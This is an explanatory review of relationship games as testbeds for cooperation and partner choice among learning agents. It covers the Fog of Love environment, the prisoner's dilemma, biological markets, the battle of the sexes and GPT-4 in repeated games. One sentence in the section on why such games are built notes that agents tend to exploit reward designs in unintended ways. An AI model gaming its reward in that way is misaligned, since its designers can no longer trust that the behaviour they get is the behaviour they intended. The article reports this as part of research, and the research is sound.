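# Simulated relationship games as testbeds for cooperation and partner choice among learning agents

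## What a relationship game is and why researchers build one

In a relationship game, agents form, keep or end lasting pairings, and each agent's payoff depends on how the two partners treat each other. The pairing sometimes represents a romance, but more often it represents any two parties who meet repeatedly and may part. Computer scientists use these games as testbeds, which are simplified environments for observing how programs behave under controlled conditions. Biologists and economists studied such games earlier, using animals, people and equations.

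Suppose two partners are deciding how to spend an evening. Each picks one of three answers without knowing the other's pick. Answer A adds a point of curiosity to the picker's character. Answer B takes away a point of satisfaction with the relationship. Answer C adds a point of discipline and takes away a point of gentleness. Each partner also has a private goal, drawn at random. One wants to become more curious and picks A, while the other wants to become less gentle and picks C. Both move a step towards their goals, but they each lose three points of satisfaction because their answers differ. If their answers had matched, they would each have gained two. The scores come from a worked example in *Fog of Love* (2026), in which Vishwanath and Omlin turn the board game of that name into an environment for learning programs. Their version keeps the game's numbers but drops its story, so the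 evening is only an illustration.

Four features make relationships useful to model. Each partner has private goals that the other can only guess at. They share an outcome, here the satisfaction score, that depends on both of them. They have a history, so each can adjust to what the other has done. And in most real relationships, either partner can leave. The Fog of Love environment omits this last feature, keeping its two agents together for 100 rounds however badly things go. Experiments on partner choice tend to let agents learn from past interactions and leave their partners, but give them no private goal beyond a higher score.

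### Agents, rewards and policies

In this literature, an agent is a program that observes a situation and picks an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick, and its reward is a number the environment returns after it acts. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to raise that reward over time by trial and error, without showing it the right action.

One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow, now and later, from taking action a in situation s. After each move the agent shifts the estimate part of the way towards what it has just experienced:

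Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action available there. The learning rate α sets the size of the shift, and the discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally acts at random to keep testing the alternatives. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) set γ at 0.99 and had their agents play at random 5 per cent of the time.

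The formula has no term for the partner, so this kind of learner treats the other agent as part of its environment. That agent is hard to learn about because it is also learning, and its behaviour keeps changing.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Most work on learning and partner choice uses the prisoner's dilemma, a simple game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the payoffs, with the row player's first.

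| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both defect, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would have got by both cooperating. The numbers vary between papers (Anastassacos and colleagues use 4 as the top payoff), but their order must stay the same, and cooperating twice must give each player more than taking turns at exploiting each other. Here, cooperating twice gives each player 6 points, and taking turns gives 5.

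A player needs a policy for repeated rounds. If it remembers only its partner's last move, it can face two situations, with two possible actions in each, so there are four policies. "Always cooperate" and "always defect" ignore the partner's last move. Tit-for-tat copies that move, and the fourth policy does the opposite. The fourth policy fades out early in the simulations by Anastassacos and colleagues.

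*The Evolution of Cooperation* recounts a computer tournament that matched every submitted strategy with every other. The winner was the simplest entry, tit-for-tat, which cooperated on the first move and then copied its opponent's previous move. A second tournament drew many more entrants, all of whom knew the earlier result, and tit-for-tat won again. The payoff table shows why it is hard to exploit. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates earns 30 points. One who always defects earns 14, with 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine.

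That arithmetic requires a partner who responds to the learner's earlier moves. If selfish learners instead meet at random and a share p of them cooperates, a cooperator expects 3p points from the next meeting, while a defector expects 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Defection earns 1 + p more, which is positive for every possible p, so the learner's estimates favour defection even when everyone else cooperates. This advantage would shrink or vanish if defecting led to worse treatment later. With random partners it does not, unless many other agents already react to a stranger's record, and early in training none of them do.

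Averaging over 14 simulation runs, Anastassacos and colleagues found that randomly paired agents quickly learned to defect and never learned a cooperative strategy. More surprisingly, two Q-learners that played each other repeatedly also ended up defecting every time. A lasting pairing makes tit-for-tat possible, but the learners still have to discover it, and defection earns more against a partner that at first moves more or less at random. Anastassacos and colleagues also note that a defection does its real harm through what the other agent learns from it, and that the immediate reward does not reflect this harm.

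### Answering a partner and choosing one

An agent can keep a partner cooperative by responding to how the partner behaves, as tit-for-tat does, or it can choose whom to play with and leave a partner that cooperates too little. Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, call models of the first kind "partner control". The players in these models have no outside options. Hammerstein and Noë think biologists relied on them for too long. By their account, decades of research have found few convincing examples of animals cooperating through repeated play alone, while the evidence for partner choice has grown steadily. They helped found the partner-choice approach, so they are not neutral, but they cite specific examples of cooperation through repeated play that later came into doubt, such as food sharing in vampire bats.

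Their case for partner choice goes back to Noë and Hammerstein (1994). *Biological Markets* compares cooperation between animals to trade and relies mostly on an invented example. A snake guards a nest in the desert, and a bird may lay her eggs there too, shading the snake's eggs with her tail. Two of the snake's eggs survive without a bird, four with a short-tailed bird, and six with a long-tailed bird. Under the snake's protection, the bird could raise six young if growing a tail took no resources, but a short tail reduces that number by one and a long tail by three.

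With one snake and one bird, the snake does best to accept whatever bird turns up, since four eggs are better than two. The bird therefore grows the short tail and gets five. With a second bird, the snake can pick the longer tail. Two short-tailed birds would each have an even chance of the place, worth 6/2 − 1 = 2 on average. But a bird that grows a long tail against a short-tailed rival is sure of the place and gets 3, while the rival gets −1. If both grow long tails, each can expect 6/2 − 3 = 0. The birds are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the outcome that is bad for them, two long tails, is best for the snake. The snake gets better treatment without any punishment because it has another bird to choose.

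The result depends on conditions that matter for any simulation of partner choice. Comparing partners has to take little effort. When it takes more, Noë and Hammerstein show, a second stable outcome appears in which choosers stop being choosy and the other side offers little. They also left cheating out of their model to focus on the effect of the market. Where partners can cheat, a victim can replace a cheater, but a cheater can also move on to someone new before the victim retaliates. So a rule such as out-for-tat, which leaves a partner who defected and stays with one who cooperated, may discipline defectors or may keep them supplied with new partners, depending on what happens to those who leave. Hammerstein and Noë see choice as an extension of partner control, since being deserted can hurt a partner as much as a defection does.

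Roberts (1998), in *Competitive altruism*, argued that when individuals differ in generosity and others can choose between them, generosity may escalate. Barclay and Willer (2007), in *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*, tested this idea with a money game, which Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun (2024) describe in *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*. Two people could each give between 0 and 10 dollars, and the experimenters doubled the gifts and divided the money between them. A newcomer then joined one of the two for another game. In two conditions the pairing was random, and the newcomer knew what each had given in only one of them. In another condition the newcomer knew and could choose. People gave more when the newcomer could choose, and the most generous were chosen more often. Barclay and Willer also found that people became more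 suspicious of generosity when there was more to gain by faking it.

The effect does not always appear. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* reports no significant rise in costly help when players could be chosen as well as watched. It suggests this may be because the chosen player in the earlier experiment received fresh money to play with, whereas in its own experiment the new partner could decide to send nothing. If so, people compete to be chosen when being chosen benefits them, as the desert birds would also lead one to expect. *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* did find more cooperation once players had a chance of being chosen.

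The chimpanzees in the study by Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues fall somewhere between. When two of them competed to have an offer of grapes accepted, they tended to raise their offers over a session, which they did not do without a rival. But their competing offers started lower, and they gave about the same total with or without a rival.

### Why build the games

One reason researchers build relationship games is to give agents moral dilemmas to train on. According to Vishwanath and Omlin, most work on ethical machines encodes duties or calculates consequences because both are easy to formalise, while virtues such as gentleness or sincerity are vague and have rarely been implemented. Role-playing games contain many choices between a character's own aims and somebody else's needs, and early choices affect what happens later. Vishwanath and Omlin want agents to act on such virtues without depending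 entirely on the design of the reward, which agents tend to exploit in unintended ways. Their method steers agents towards favoured actions during training, but somebody still has to decide which traits to favour and write the test for which answers express them.

Anastassacos and colleagues want agents to cooperate without having their rewards altered. Other researchers had produced cooperation by adding a preference for equal outcomes or a bonus for influencing others. But where no single party controls all the agents, it may be impossible to give every one of them a cooperative reward. The alternative is to leave the agents selfish and change their environment, for example by letting them choose partners, so that cooperating earns them more reward. Whoever sets the environment's rules then has the power that the reward designer had before.

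Researchers also build these games to compare the results with human data. Anastassacos and colleagues chose the repeated prisoner's dilemma partly because biologists and behavioural economists know it well, which lets them compare what the programs learn with what people and animals do. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) presents reinforcement learning as a new way to explain cooperation, after older game-theoretic predictions often failed to match behavioural experiments. Relationship games can add partner choice, which those experiments often leave out. *Why humans might help strangers* points out that many laboratory games assign people their partners, whereas outside the laboratory people usually pick their partners and drop the unproductive ones.

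Most results on learning and partner choice nevertheless come from abstract games, and few environments depict romance. Two recent papers, for example, both use the prisoner's dilemma. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) gives each agent one neural network for playing the game and another for selecting an opponent. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) analyses fixed rules for staying with a partner or switching. In both studies, an agent's only information about a partner is a record of moves and a stream of payoffs. Findings from such games concern incentives, so they apply to couples, or to an assistant and its user, only to the extent that the incentives are similar.

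Games that look more like human relationships often use persona agents, which are language models instructed to act as a described person, such as one half of a couple. A persona agent can talk about jealousy or a ruined dinner, which a Q-learner cannot, but its weights usually stay fixed throughout the game, and it adapts only through what is in its prompt. When a Q-learner stops defecting, the game's rewards have changed its policy, and a researcher can alter the payoffs and see whether the change persists. A persona agent, however, may forgive its partner more because of the model's earlier training on human writing, or the wording of its instructions, than because of anything at stake in the game.

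## Fog of Love: two agents with private goals and one relationship

Fog of Love is a board game in which two players each invent a character and play through the couple's relationship. Its designer, Jacob Jaskov, writes in Floodgate Games' *Fog of Love Rule Book* that almost all games are about conflict, competition or optimisation, and that he wanted one about relationships and building trust. Vishwanath and Omlin turned the game into an optimisation problem so that learning agents could play it. The meaning of their results depends a good deal on which rules they kept.

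### The board game

Each player gets five trait cards, keeps three and hides them from the other player. A trait card sets a goal on one of six dimensions: discipline, curiosity, extraversion, sensitivity, gentleness and sincerity. Players' choices during the game earn tokens pointing up or down on these dimensions, and a goal of +3 in gentleness requires three more up tokens than down tokens at the end. Some goals count both players' tokens together. Each character also has a score for satisfaction with the relationship, which never drops below zero. Meeting a trait goal adds to this score at the end.

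Winning depends on a destiny card. Both players start with the same destinies, secretly discard most of them and settle on one in the finale. A player who chooses Unconditional Love stays in the relationship and needs the partner to reach 40 points of satisfaction, regardless of their own. Other destinies end in a break-up. The players may talk about where the relationship is going, and may lie about it, but they may not discuss which answer to pick in a scene, so they have to guess from what they have seen of each other.

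In many scenes both players choose in secret and reveal their choices together. One such scene is an argument at a restaurant. A player who apologises loses 2 points of satisfaction and gives the partner 2. A player who insists on being right gains 1 and takes 1 from the partner, and if both insist, each loses another 2. Calling off the fight costs the player 1. Added up, with the row player's change first, the effects are these:

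| | Partner apologises | Partner insists | Partner calls it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player apologises** | 0, 0 | −3, +3 | −2, +1 |
| **Player insists** | +3, −3 | −2, −2 | +1, −2 |
| **Player calls it off** | +1, −2 | −2, +1 | −1, −1 |

Insisting never earns a player less satisfaction than the other answers, but two players who insist end up worse off than two who apologise, so this is very nearly a prisoner's dilemma. Matching choices have no value of their own here, since two players who both insist have also matched. According to the rule book, matching choices often bring more satisfaction, but not always.

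### What the environment keeps

Vishwanath and Omlin keep the six traits, the hidden trait goals, the satisfaction score and the simultaneous choice, but drop the chapters, destinies and dramatic elements. Instead of a destiny, each agent has a fixed goal of +30 satisfaction, modelled on the Equal Partners destiny, alongside trait goals that change from episode to episode. Each episode lasts 100 randomly generated scenes, each with three options that change the traits or satisfaction of whoever picks them. A match condition then sets how much satisfaction both agents gain if they picked the same option and how much they lose if they did not.

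These cuts limit how the agents can affect each other and their relationship. In the restaurant, a player can give something up to benefit the partner or gain something in a way that leaves the partner worse off. In the environment, an option changes only the scores of the agent that picks it, so the agents affect each other only by matching or failing to match. They also cannot apologise. An agent's behaviour in one scene affects later scenes only through the running scores. Because the environment leaves out destinies, the agents cannot break up.

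Each agent sees 44 numbers. Seven are its own goals (for six traits and satisfaction), seven are its own current scores, seven are its partner's current scores, 21 describe the three options, and two give the match condition. An agent doesn't see its partner's goals but could partly infer them, because a partner whose gentleness keeps falling probably wants it low.

The mismatched evening described earlier comes from a sample scene that shows how the scoring works. Player 1 begins with gentleness at −2 and sensitivity at −1, and wants to reach −3 in gentleness and +5 in sincerity. Player 2 begins with discipline at +2 and wants +4 in curiosity and −4 in sincerity. Player 1 picks answer C and reaches its gentleness goal. C also adds discipline, which makes no difference because Player 1 has no goal for it. Player 2 picks answer A and moves from 0 to 1 in curiosity.

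Each player gets a reward of 1 for a step towards a goal. If C had lowered sincerity instead of raising discipline, Player 1 would have moved towards one goal and away from the other, and earned a reward of 0. The mismatch leaves both players with a satisfaction of −3 and 99 scenes to go.

If both had picked A, Player 1 would have given up its one-point step in gentleness, and both would be at +2. If both had picked C, Player 2 would have given up its one-point step in curiosity instead. Either way, each player would have 5 more points of satisfaction. The sincerity goals are harder to reconcile. They point in opposite directions, so whenever the two agents agree on an option that changes sincerity, one of them moves away from its goal.

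The reward of 1 in this example leaves out the lost satisfaction. Elsewhere Vishwanath and Omlin say the reward also covers the satisfaction goal, so it is unclear whether the agents earn anything for matching. Some of the results suggest they do not.

### How often the partners have to agree

A little arithmetic shows how hard the satisfaction goal is. Suppose every scene used the sample's bonus of 2 and penalty of 3, and ignore any satisfaction that the options themselves carry. If the agents match in a share q of the 100 scenes, their satisfaction changes by

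100 [2q − 3(1 − q)] = 100 (5q − 3)

To reach +30, the two agents must match in 66 of 100 scenes (q = 0.66). Agents that pick independently at random match in a third of the scenes and would end at about −133.

These numbers are only an illustration. The paper's appendix limits match values to between −1 and 1 and running scores to between −50 and 50, so the sample scene does not fit the environment it describes. With a bonus of 1 and a penalty of 1, the total becomes 100(2q − 1). The agents then need to match in 65 per cent of scenes, and random choice gives a total of about −33. The required rate hardly changes, and in both cases the agents have to agree about twice as often as they would by chance.

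Two agents can easily match every time by always picking the first option, whatever the scene contains and whatever their private goals are. Any other option would work as well if both settled on it, and agents that train together have plenty of opportunity to do so.

### The baseline learner

Vishwanath and Omlin compare their method with an existing algorithm, multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG). MADDPG gives each agent an actor, a neural network that turns the agent's observations into a probability for each option. A second kind of network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from a choice, given what both agents did. The agents store their experience as they play, and training on batches of it improves the critic's estimates and shifts each actor towards choices with higher estimated reward.

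OpenAI's *Learning to cooperate, compete, and communicate*, which introduced the algorithm, describes it as centralised learning with decentralised execution. After training, each actor decides from its own observations, without the critic. During training, the critic partly solves the problem that a simple Q-learner has with a partner who is also learning, because it can attribute part of a result to the partner's actions.

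Vishwanath and Omlin describe a single critic shared by both agents. CleanMARL's guide *Multi-Agent Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* notes that agents with individual rewards can have separate critics, each of which still takes every agent's actions as input. Separate critics might have made a stronger baseline, since the two agents in Fog of Love pursue different private goals, but Vishwanath and Omlin do not report that comparison.

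### A penalty for departing from a template

Their own method, affinity-based reinforcement learning, adds a preference for certain actions to the training objective and leaves the reward unchanged. The method comes from finance. In *Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Affinity for Personalized Prosperity Management*, Maree and Omlin (2022) trained investing agents to make a profit while favouring the assets that a given personality might prefer. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022), which proposed applying the method to moral dilemmas in games, reports that a highly conscientious agent favoured property and an extraverted one favoured shares, although both were maximising the same profit.

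The first moral dilemma came from Papers, Please, a computer game about an immigration officer who earns a salary for processing travellers correctly and pays a penalty for mistakes. The day's earnings have to cover food or heating for the officer's family, and some travellers offer bribes. Vishwanath and Omlin used the method to steer an agent towards refusing bribes and feeding the family whenever it could, while still saving money. They now say this experiment resolved only one dilemma and offered few actions. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a critique of work in this area, adds that the setting had a single agent and externally fixed chances of arrest, and that results depended heavily on how designers set the preference and its strength. Fog of Love addresses the single-agent criticism by adding a second agent.

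The method works by subtracting a penalty L from the expected reward:

J = E[R] − λL

L = (1/M) Σ [pⱼ − π₀(j)]²

Here pⱼ is the probability that the agent's current policy gives to option j, and π₀(j) is the probability that the designer would like it to give. The set of preferred probabilities serves as a template. M is the number of options, which is three in Fog of Love, and λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. An agent that follows the template exactly pays nothing. (The paper prints one version of L without the square, which must be a slip. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so without the square the differences would always cancel to zero.)

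In the simplest version the template is the same in every scene. An agent with a "global affinity" for option 1, for example, has the template 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, regardless of what option 1 contains. The "localised" version picks a template to suit the situation. If the designer wants an agent to favour gentleness, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Check whether the agent has a gentleness goal in this episode. If it has none, no preference applies.
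2. Compare its current gentleness with the goal. If it has already got there, no preference applies.
3. Go through the options in order and stop at the first one that moves gentleness in the right direction.
4. Give that option a preferred probability of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each, then penalise the agent for departing from these numbers.

Vishwanath and Omlin give an example in which the agent wants +5 in gentleness. Option 1 lowers sensitivity, option 2 raises gentleness but lowers satisfaction, and option 3 raises satisfaction. The template is therefore 0.2, 0.6, 0.2. If the agent's policy gives the options probabilities of 0.32, 0.05 and 0.63, strongly favoring option 3, the squared differences from the template are 0.0144, 0.3025 and 0.1849, which average about 0.167.

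The effect of that number depends on λ. Vishwanath and Omlin set λ at 5 for agents that favour a trait, which makes the penalty about 0.84, a little less than one step towards a goal is worth. They set it at 1000 for agents that favour satisfaction, which would raise the penalty for the same departure to 167. A reward of 1 in every future scene, discounted at the paper's rate of 0.95, adds up to no more than 20, so an agent at the higher setting has little reason to do anything except follow the template.

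### What the agents achieved

The main measure is the success rate, the share of all goals that the agents meet in an episode. Going past a goal counts as meeting it. A second measure, the goal error, adds up how far an agent ended from the goals it missed. For example, an agent might want 4 in gentleness, 20 in satisfaction and −5 in sensitivity, and finish with 5, 4 and 2. It has met one goal out of three, gentleness, and its goal error is 16 + 7 = 23. The table also gives the average reward per test episode.

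| Pair of agents | Success rate | Goal error | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no template | 0.39 | 77.7 | 29.7 |
| Template spread evenly over the options | 0.57 | 26.4 | 34.8 |
| Both favour the same option (3 pairs) | 0.52 to 0.69 | 15.7 to 25.5 | 15.1 to 31.7 |
| Each favours a different option (6 pairs) | 0.36 to 0.49 | 34.2 to 48.8 | 38.1 to 44.8 |
| Each favours one trait (4 pairs) | 0.58 to 0.63 | 30.5 to 60.2 | 31.5 to 35.4 |
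| Both favour satisfaction | 0.65 | 13.1 | −8.0 |

Agents that favour the same option do well because they match often and so nearly always meet the satisfaction goal, as Vishwanath and Omlin explain. The option itself is no better than any other, since its contents are random.

Vishwanath and Omlin write that agents with global affinities have a consistently higher success rate than the baseline, but of the six pairs whose agents favour different options, one has a success rate of 0.36, below the baseline's 0.39, and two more have 0.40. Because the options are random and the rules treat both players the same, the six pairs are effectively repeats of one experiment. Their success rates average about 0.43 and span a range of 0.13, so a difference of 0.04 from the baseline could easily be chance. The goal error did fall in all six pairs.

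The pair with the evenly spread template deserves more attention than the paper gives it. *Symbolic Explanation of Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Markov Models* (2022) relates such a template to a standard technique that encourages agents to explore. Although the even template expresses no preference, it raised the success rate from 0.39 to 0.57 and improved the other two measures. Vishwanath and Omlin attribute the improvement to regularisation, meaning that the penalty keeps the agents from settling too narrowly on what they learned first. If so, the trait templates should be compared with the even template rather than the baseline, which reduces their overall gain to between 0.01 and 0.06.

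Agents trained with a trait template that favoured one trait met their goal for it 98 or 99 per cent of the time, against slightly more than half the time for the baseline. Vishwanath and Omlin regard this as their most important result. It held across random scenes and changing goals, and the agents kept earning about as much reward as before. It is also close to what the penalty is designed to produce, since the procedure points out a helpful option in each scene until the agent reaches its goal.

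Vishwanath and Omlin then gave agents several favoured traits at once. When Player 2 favoured all six traits and Player 1 none, Player 2's success on its favoured traits dropped to 86 per cent. When the roles were reversed, Player 1's success was 98 per cent. Vishwanath and Omlin suggest that the preferences interfered with each other in the first case, because one option can help one trait and harm another, but the same conflicts arise in both cases. The two pairs of agents differ only in which player has the preferences, yet their goal errors (34 and 58) and average rewards (39 and 22) also differ widely. These differences give a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance when each one averages seven runs.

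### The satisfaction result

Agents trained to favour satisfaction met their satisfaction goal in 95 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for the baseline. Their success on traits barely changed, at 53 per cent compared with the baseline's 52. The overall success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.65.

The paper does not report the average number of trait goals per agent, but these figures are consistent with about 2.4, plus the one satisfaction goal. On that assumption, nearly all of the overall gain comes from satisfaction. A pair that always met the satisfaction goal and matched the baseline on traits would score about 0.66. Two of the three pairs that favoured the same option scored 0.68 and 0.69, so agents with a blind preference for one option did at least as well overall as agents trained to pursue satisfaction.

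The localised procedure may lead to much the same behaviour. When both agents favour satisfaction and both are short of 30, the procedure picks the first option that raises satisfaction. If both agents see the same options in the same order, it directs them to the same one, even if neither knows anything about the other. The sample scene contains no such option, so there the procedure would not favour any option. But if the options' satisfaction values fall evenly on −1, 0 and +1, about 70 per cent of scenes contain an option that raises satisfaction, which is more than the match rate the agents need. Each agent also gains the satisfaction that the option carries.

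Vishwanath and Omlin argue instead that an agent's choices gradually reveal its goals, and that its partner can then make altruistic decisions based on those goals. This is possible in the environment because each agent can see the other's scores, but none of the experiments tests whether it happens. One could hide the partner's scores during play and see whether performance falls, or compare the trained agents with a pair programmed always to pick option 1. One could also use cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, since a habit shared by two agents may be useless with a third. A pair that took account of both sets of private goals should also meet more trait goals than the baseline, perhaps by taking turns giving way, but these agents did not.

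The much higher penalty needed for satisfaction (1000 rather than 5) also has more than one possible explanation. Vishwanath and Omlin take it as a sign that agents in this environment are less inclined to cooperate and need extra incentive. That would be an interesting finding about selfish learners if the reward already encouraged cooperation. They state that cooperative choices bring higher rewards, but pairs that favoured the same option received lower rewards than pairs that favoured different ones, and the agents with the best satisfaction scores received the lowest. The reward in the sample scene also ignores the penalty for mismatching. Together, this suggests that matching contributed little or nothing to the reward. The baseline agents, which meet the satisfaction goal 8 per cent of the time, may never have had an incentive to pursue it.

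It is also odd that the average reward fell from 29.69 to −8.02 while the agents met just as many trait goals. This may be because the reward, as described, gives points for every step in a goal's direction, even after the agent has reached the goal. A baseline agent can keep collecting points for gentleness it no longer needs, while the success rate counts that goal only once. Whatever the cause, reward is a poor guide here to whether the agents met their goals, and Vishwanath and Omlin acknowledge that it does not give a complete picture.

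They also varied the penalty λ from 0.001 to 100,000. As it grew, satisfaction success approached 100 per cent, while average reward steadily declined. The overall success rate peaked twice, at 0.1 and at 1000. When satisfaction was excluded from that rate, the second peak moved to 100 and the general trend was downwards. So although trait success was flat at 1000, stronger pressure towards agreement does eventually make the agents less successful at their private goals. The complaint in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* about sensitivity to the penalty's strength also applies to this environment.

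These results come from few runs. The baseline figures average 24 runs, and those for favoured traits average 10, 7 or 5. The paper gives no error bars and no results for agents that choose at random. No people played the environment, so nobody knows how a human couple would score, or whether people would find the agents' behaviour as easy to interpret as Vishwanath and Omlin say it is. The paper is a preprint dated 3 June 2026, and no revised or peer-reviewed version seems to have appeared by early October.

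Because neither agent can leave, the environment also can't be used to test whether a satisfied partner is worth having. An agent that ignores its partner loses satisfaction points, but the partner stays. In the board game, by contrast, a player has to worry that the other has kept a destiny that ends in a break-up, because a break-up makes several destinies fail.

### Whether this is virtue

Vishwanath and Omlin call their agents virtuous in a functional sense, which they take from the machine ethicists Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. In this sense, an artificial agent can act with some autonomy and some sensitivity to moral considerations without being a moral agent in the way humans are. Vishwanath and Omlin stress that human virtues differ from those of an AI system.

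Vishwanath and Omlin start their argument from Aristotle, who held that people become virtuous by following role models and learning from experience. In their analogy, the template stands in for the role model and trial-and-error learning for experience. Aristotle also held that virtue lies between extremes, and they compare this to the balance an agent finds between its template and its reward.

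Vishwanath and Omlin draw on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre to argue that numbers in a game can be virtues. MacIntyre held that virtues belong to social practices, which are cooperative activities with rules and with both individual and shared aims. The virtues of chess, such as analytic skill and competitive intensity, differ from those of nursing. If Fog of Love is a practice of this kind, then gentleness and sincerity are virtues within it, and an agent disposed to excel at them has those virtues in the functional sense. MacIntyre also expects people to reflect on whether a practice makes them better. Vishwanath and Omlin concede that current AI cannot reflect in this way and leave the task to the engineers.

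The weakest part of the argument is the link between the numbers and the virtues they are named after. An option in the environment contains only a labeled number, like "gentleness −1", and does not describe an act such as speaking harshly or breaking a promise. Swapping the gentleness and discipline labels throughout would not change how the agents behave.

A further problem is that many of the goals are negative. Player 2's goal in the sample scene is −4 in sincerity, and the board game describes the lower end of that scale as deceitful, pretentious and self-centred. The localised procedure treats negative goals just like positive ones. It therefore pushes an agent with an affinity for sincerity and a goal of −4 towards insincere options, and counts reaching −4 as a success for the virtue of sincerity. The success rates of 98 and 99 per cent combine both kinds of goal, so they measure only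 how reliably an agent reaches an assigned number. A designer who wanted virtuous agents would have to assign goals that correspond to virtue.

The comparison with the golden mean is loose for a similar reason. Aristotle's brave person avoids both cowardice and recklessness, so a trait can be excessive as well as deficient. In Fog of Love, an agent that wants 4 in gentleness and ends with 40 has fully met its goal. Vishwanath and Omlin describe a balance between two pressures in training, neither of which represents an excess of gentleness.

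Other work on artificial virtue leaves more for the agent to learn. In Stenseke's *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022), a virtue is also a trained tendency to act in a certain way, but the agent strengthens it when the resulting action raises a measure of flourishing and weakens it when it doesn't. In Fog of Love, the designer fixes the template in advance, and the couple's outcomes don't change it.

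Some philosophers would reject both approaches. At a conference in Rome in March 2026, the Dominican scholar Alejandro Crosthwaite argued that virtue "is not correct output" but right reason in an agent that determines itself (reported by Mares in *Can AI be a tool for virtue?*). He was talking about large language models, but his objection would apply at least as well to a network choosing among three options. Vishwanath and Omlin could accept most of it, since they claim virtue only in the functional sense.

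Stated without the word "virtue", the claim is that a designer can make an agent lean reliably towards chosen actions without rewriting its reward, and can say in advance which way it will lean. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* presents this as a practical way to train agents that stay close to preferred behaviour when incentives, partners or circumstances change. Vishwanath and Omlin varied the scenes and goals, but tested each agent only with the partner it had trained with.

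## The battle of the sexes: partners who want different evenings together

In the Fog of Love environment, two agents can satisfy their shared goal by settling on any option, because every match earns the same bonus. Agreement is harder when the partners prefer different options. In *Games and Decisions* (1957), R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a man and a woman who must each choose where to spend the evening but cannot talk beforehand. He prefers a prize fight and she prefers a ballet, but both would rather be together than apart. The game is known as the battle of the sexes, though some authors now call it Bach or Stravinsky and make it about two concerts.

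The payoffs below come from a later version that replaces the prize fight with football. The first partner prefers football and the second prefers ballet.

| | Second partner picks football | Second partner picks ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **First partner picks football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **First partner picks ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

### Why taking turns pays

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing alone. This game has two in which nobody randomises: both partners pick football, or both pick ballet. In a third, both randomise. If the second partner picks football with probability q, the first expects 10q points from football and 7(1 − q) from ballet. These are equal when q = 7/17, and only then does the first partner have no reason to prefer one option. The same calculation applies the other way round, so each partner picks their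 own favourite with probability 10/17. The chance that they meet is

2 × (10/17) × (7/17) = 140/289

or about 48 per cent, and each earns 4.1 points a round on average. Either partner would do better in a couple where they always gave in, which is worth 7.

Changing the odds hardly helps. If both partners flip fair coins, they meet half the time and earn 4.25 each per round on average. This is the most they can get by choosing independently at random if both have the same probability of picking their own favourite. If they take turns, they always meet and average 8.5 each, twice as much. The totals over ten rounds are as follows.

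| How the couple plays | First partner | Second partner |
|---|---|---|
| Each always picks their own favourite | 0 | 0 |
| Both randomise as in the mixed equilibrium | 41 (on average) | 41 (on average) |
| Both always pick football | 100 | 70 |
| They take turns | 85 | 85 |

Turn-taking works because both partners can see what happened last time and use it to decide whose turn it is. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) lists it as a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. It needs no threats, because a partner who goes to football on a ballet night gets 0 instead of 7, and gains nothing later if the other partner keeps alternating.

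The difficulty in the battle of the sexes is agreeing on a plan and sharing its benefits fairly. If one partner announced "I'm going to the ballet" and was believed, they would have a plan, because the other's best reply is to come along. In the prisoner's dilemma, selfish players keep cooperating only if defecting lowers their later payoffs. Partners who always go to football earn as many points in total as partners who take turns, and the one who prefers ballet can't do better by changing plans alone, but the other gets their way every night.

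### A language model that kept choosing its favourite

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues tested five now-superseded models: OpenAI's GPT-4, text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B. The 2023 preprint covered only the OpenAI models and had no human players.

The models played 144 games with two players and two options, for ten rounds each. The prompt described the payoffs in plain sentences, labelled the options J and F, and listed the results so far. The model had to choose with a single token, so it could not reason in writing first. It could learn about its partner only from the list of results.

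Akata and colleagues divided each player's score by the most it could have earned if both players had always acted in its interest. GPT-4 reached 0.87 in games like the prisoner's dilemma and 0.80 in the family of games that includes the battle of the sexes. The lower score is little evidence by itself that GPT-4 played worse, because even partners who take turns perfectly in the battle of the sexes score only 0.85.

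A better test paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternated between the options, as people often learn to do in this game. The program began with GPT-4's favourite, which GPT-4 picked in all ten rounds, so the two met in only five. With the payoffs above, GPT-4 earned 50 points and its partner 35. If GPT-4 had followed the alternation, each would have earned 85. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 stopped cooperating for good after a single defection. That is sound play for a selfish player who knows which round is the last, but in the battle of the sexes GPT-4's inflexibility lowered its own score as well as its partner's.

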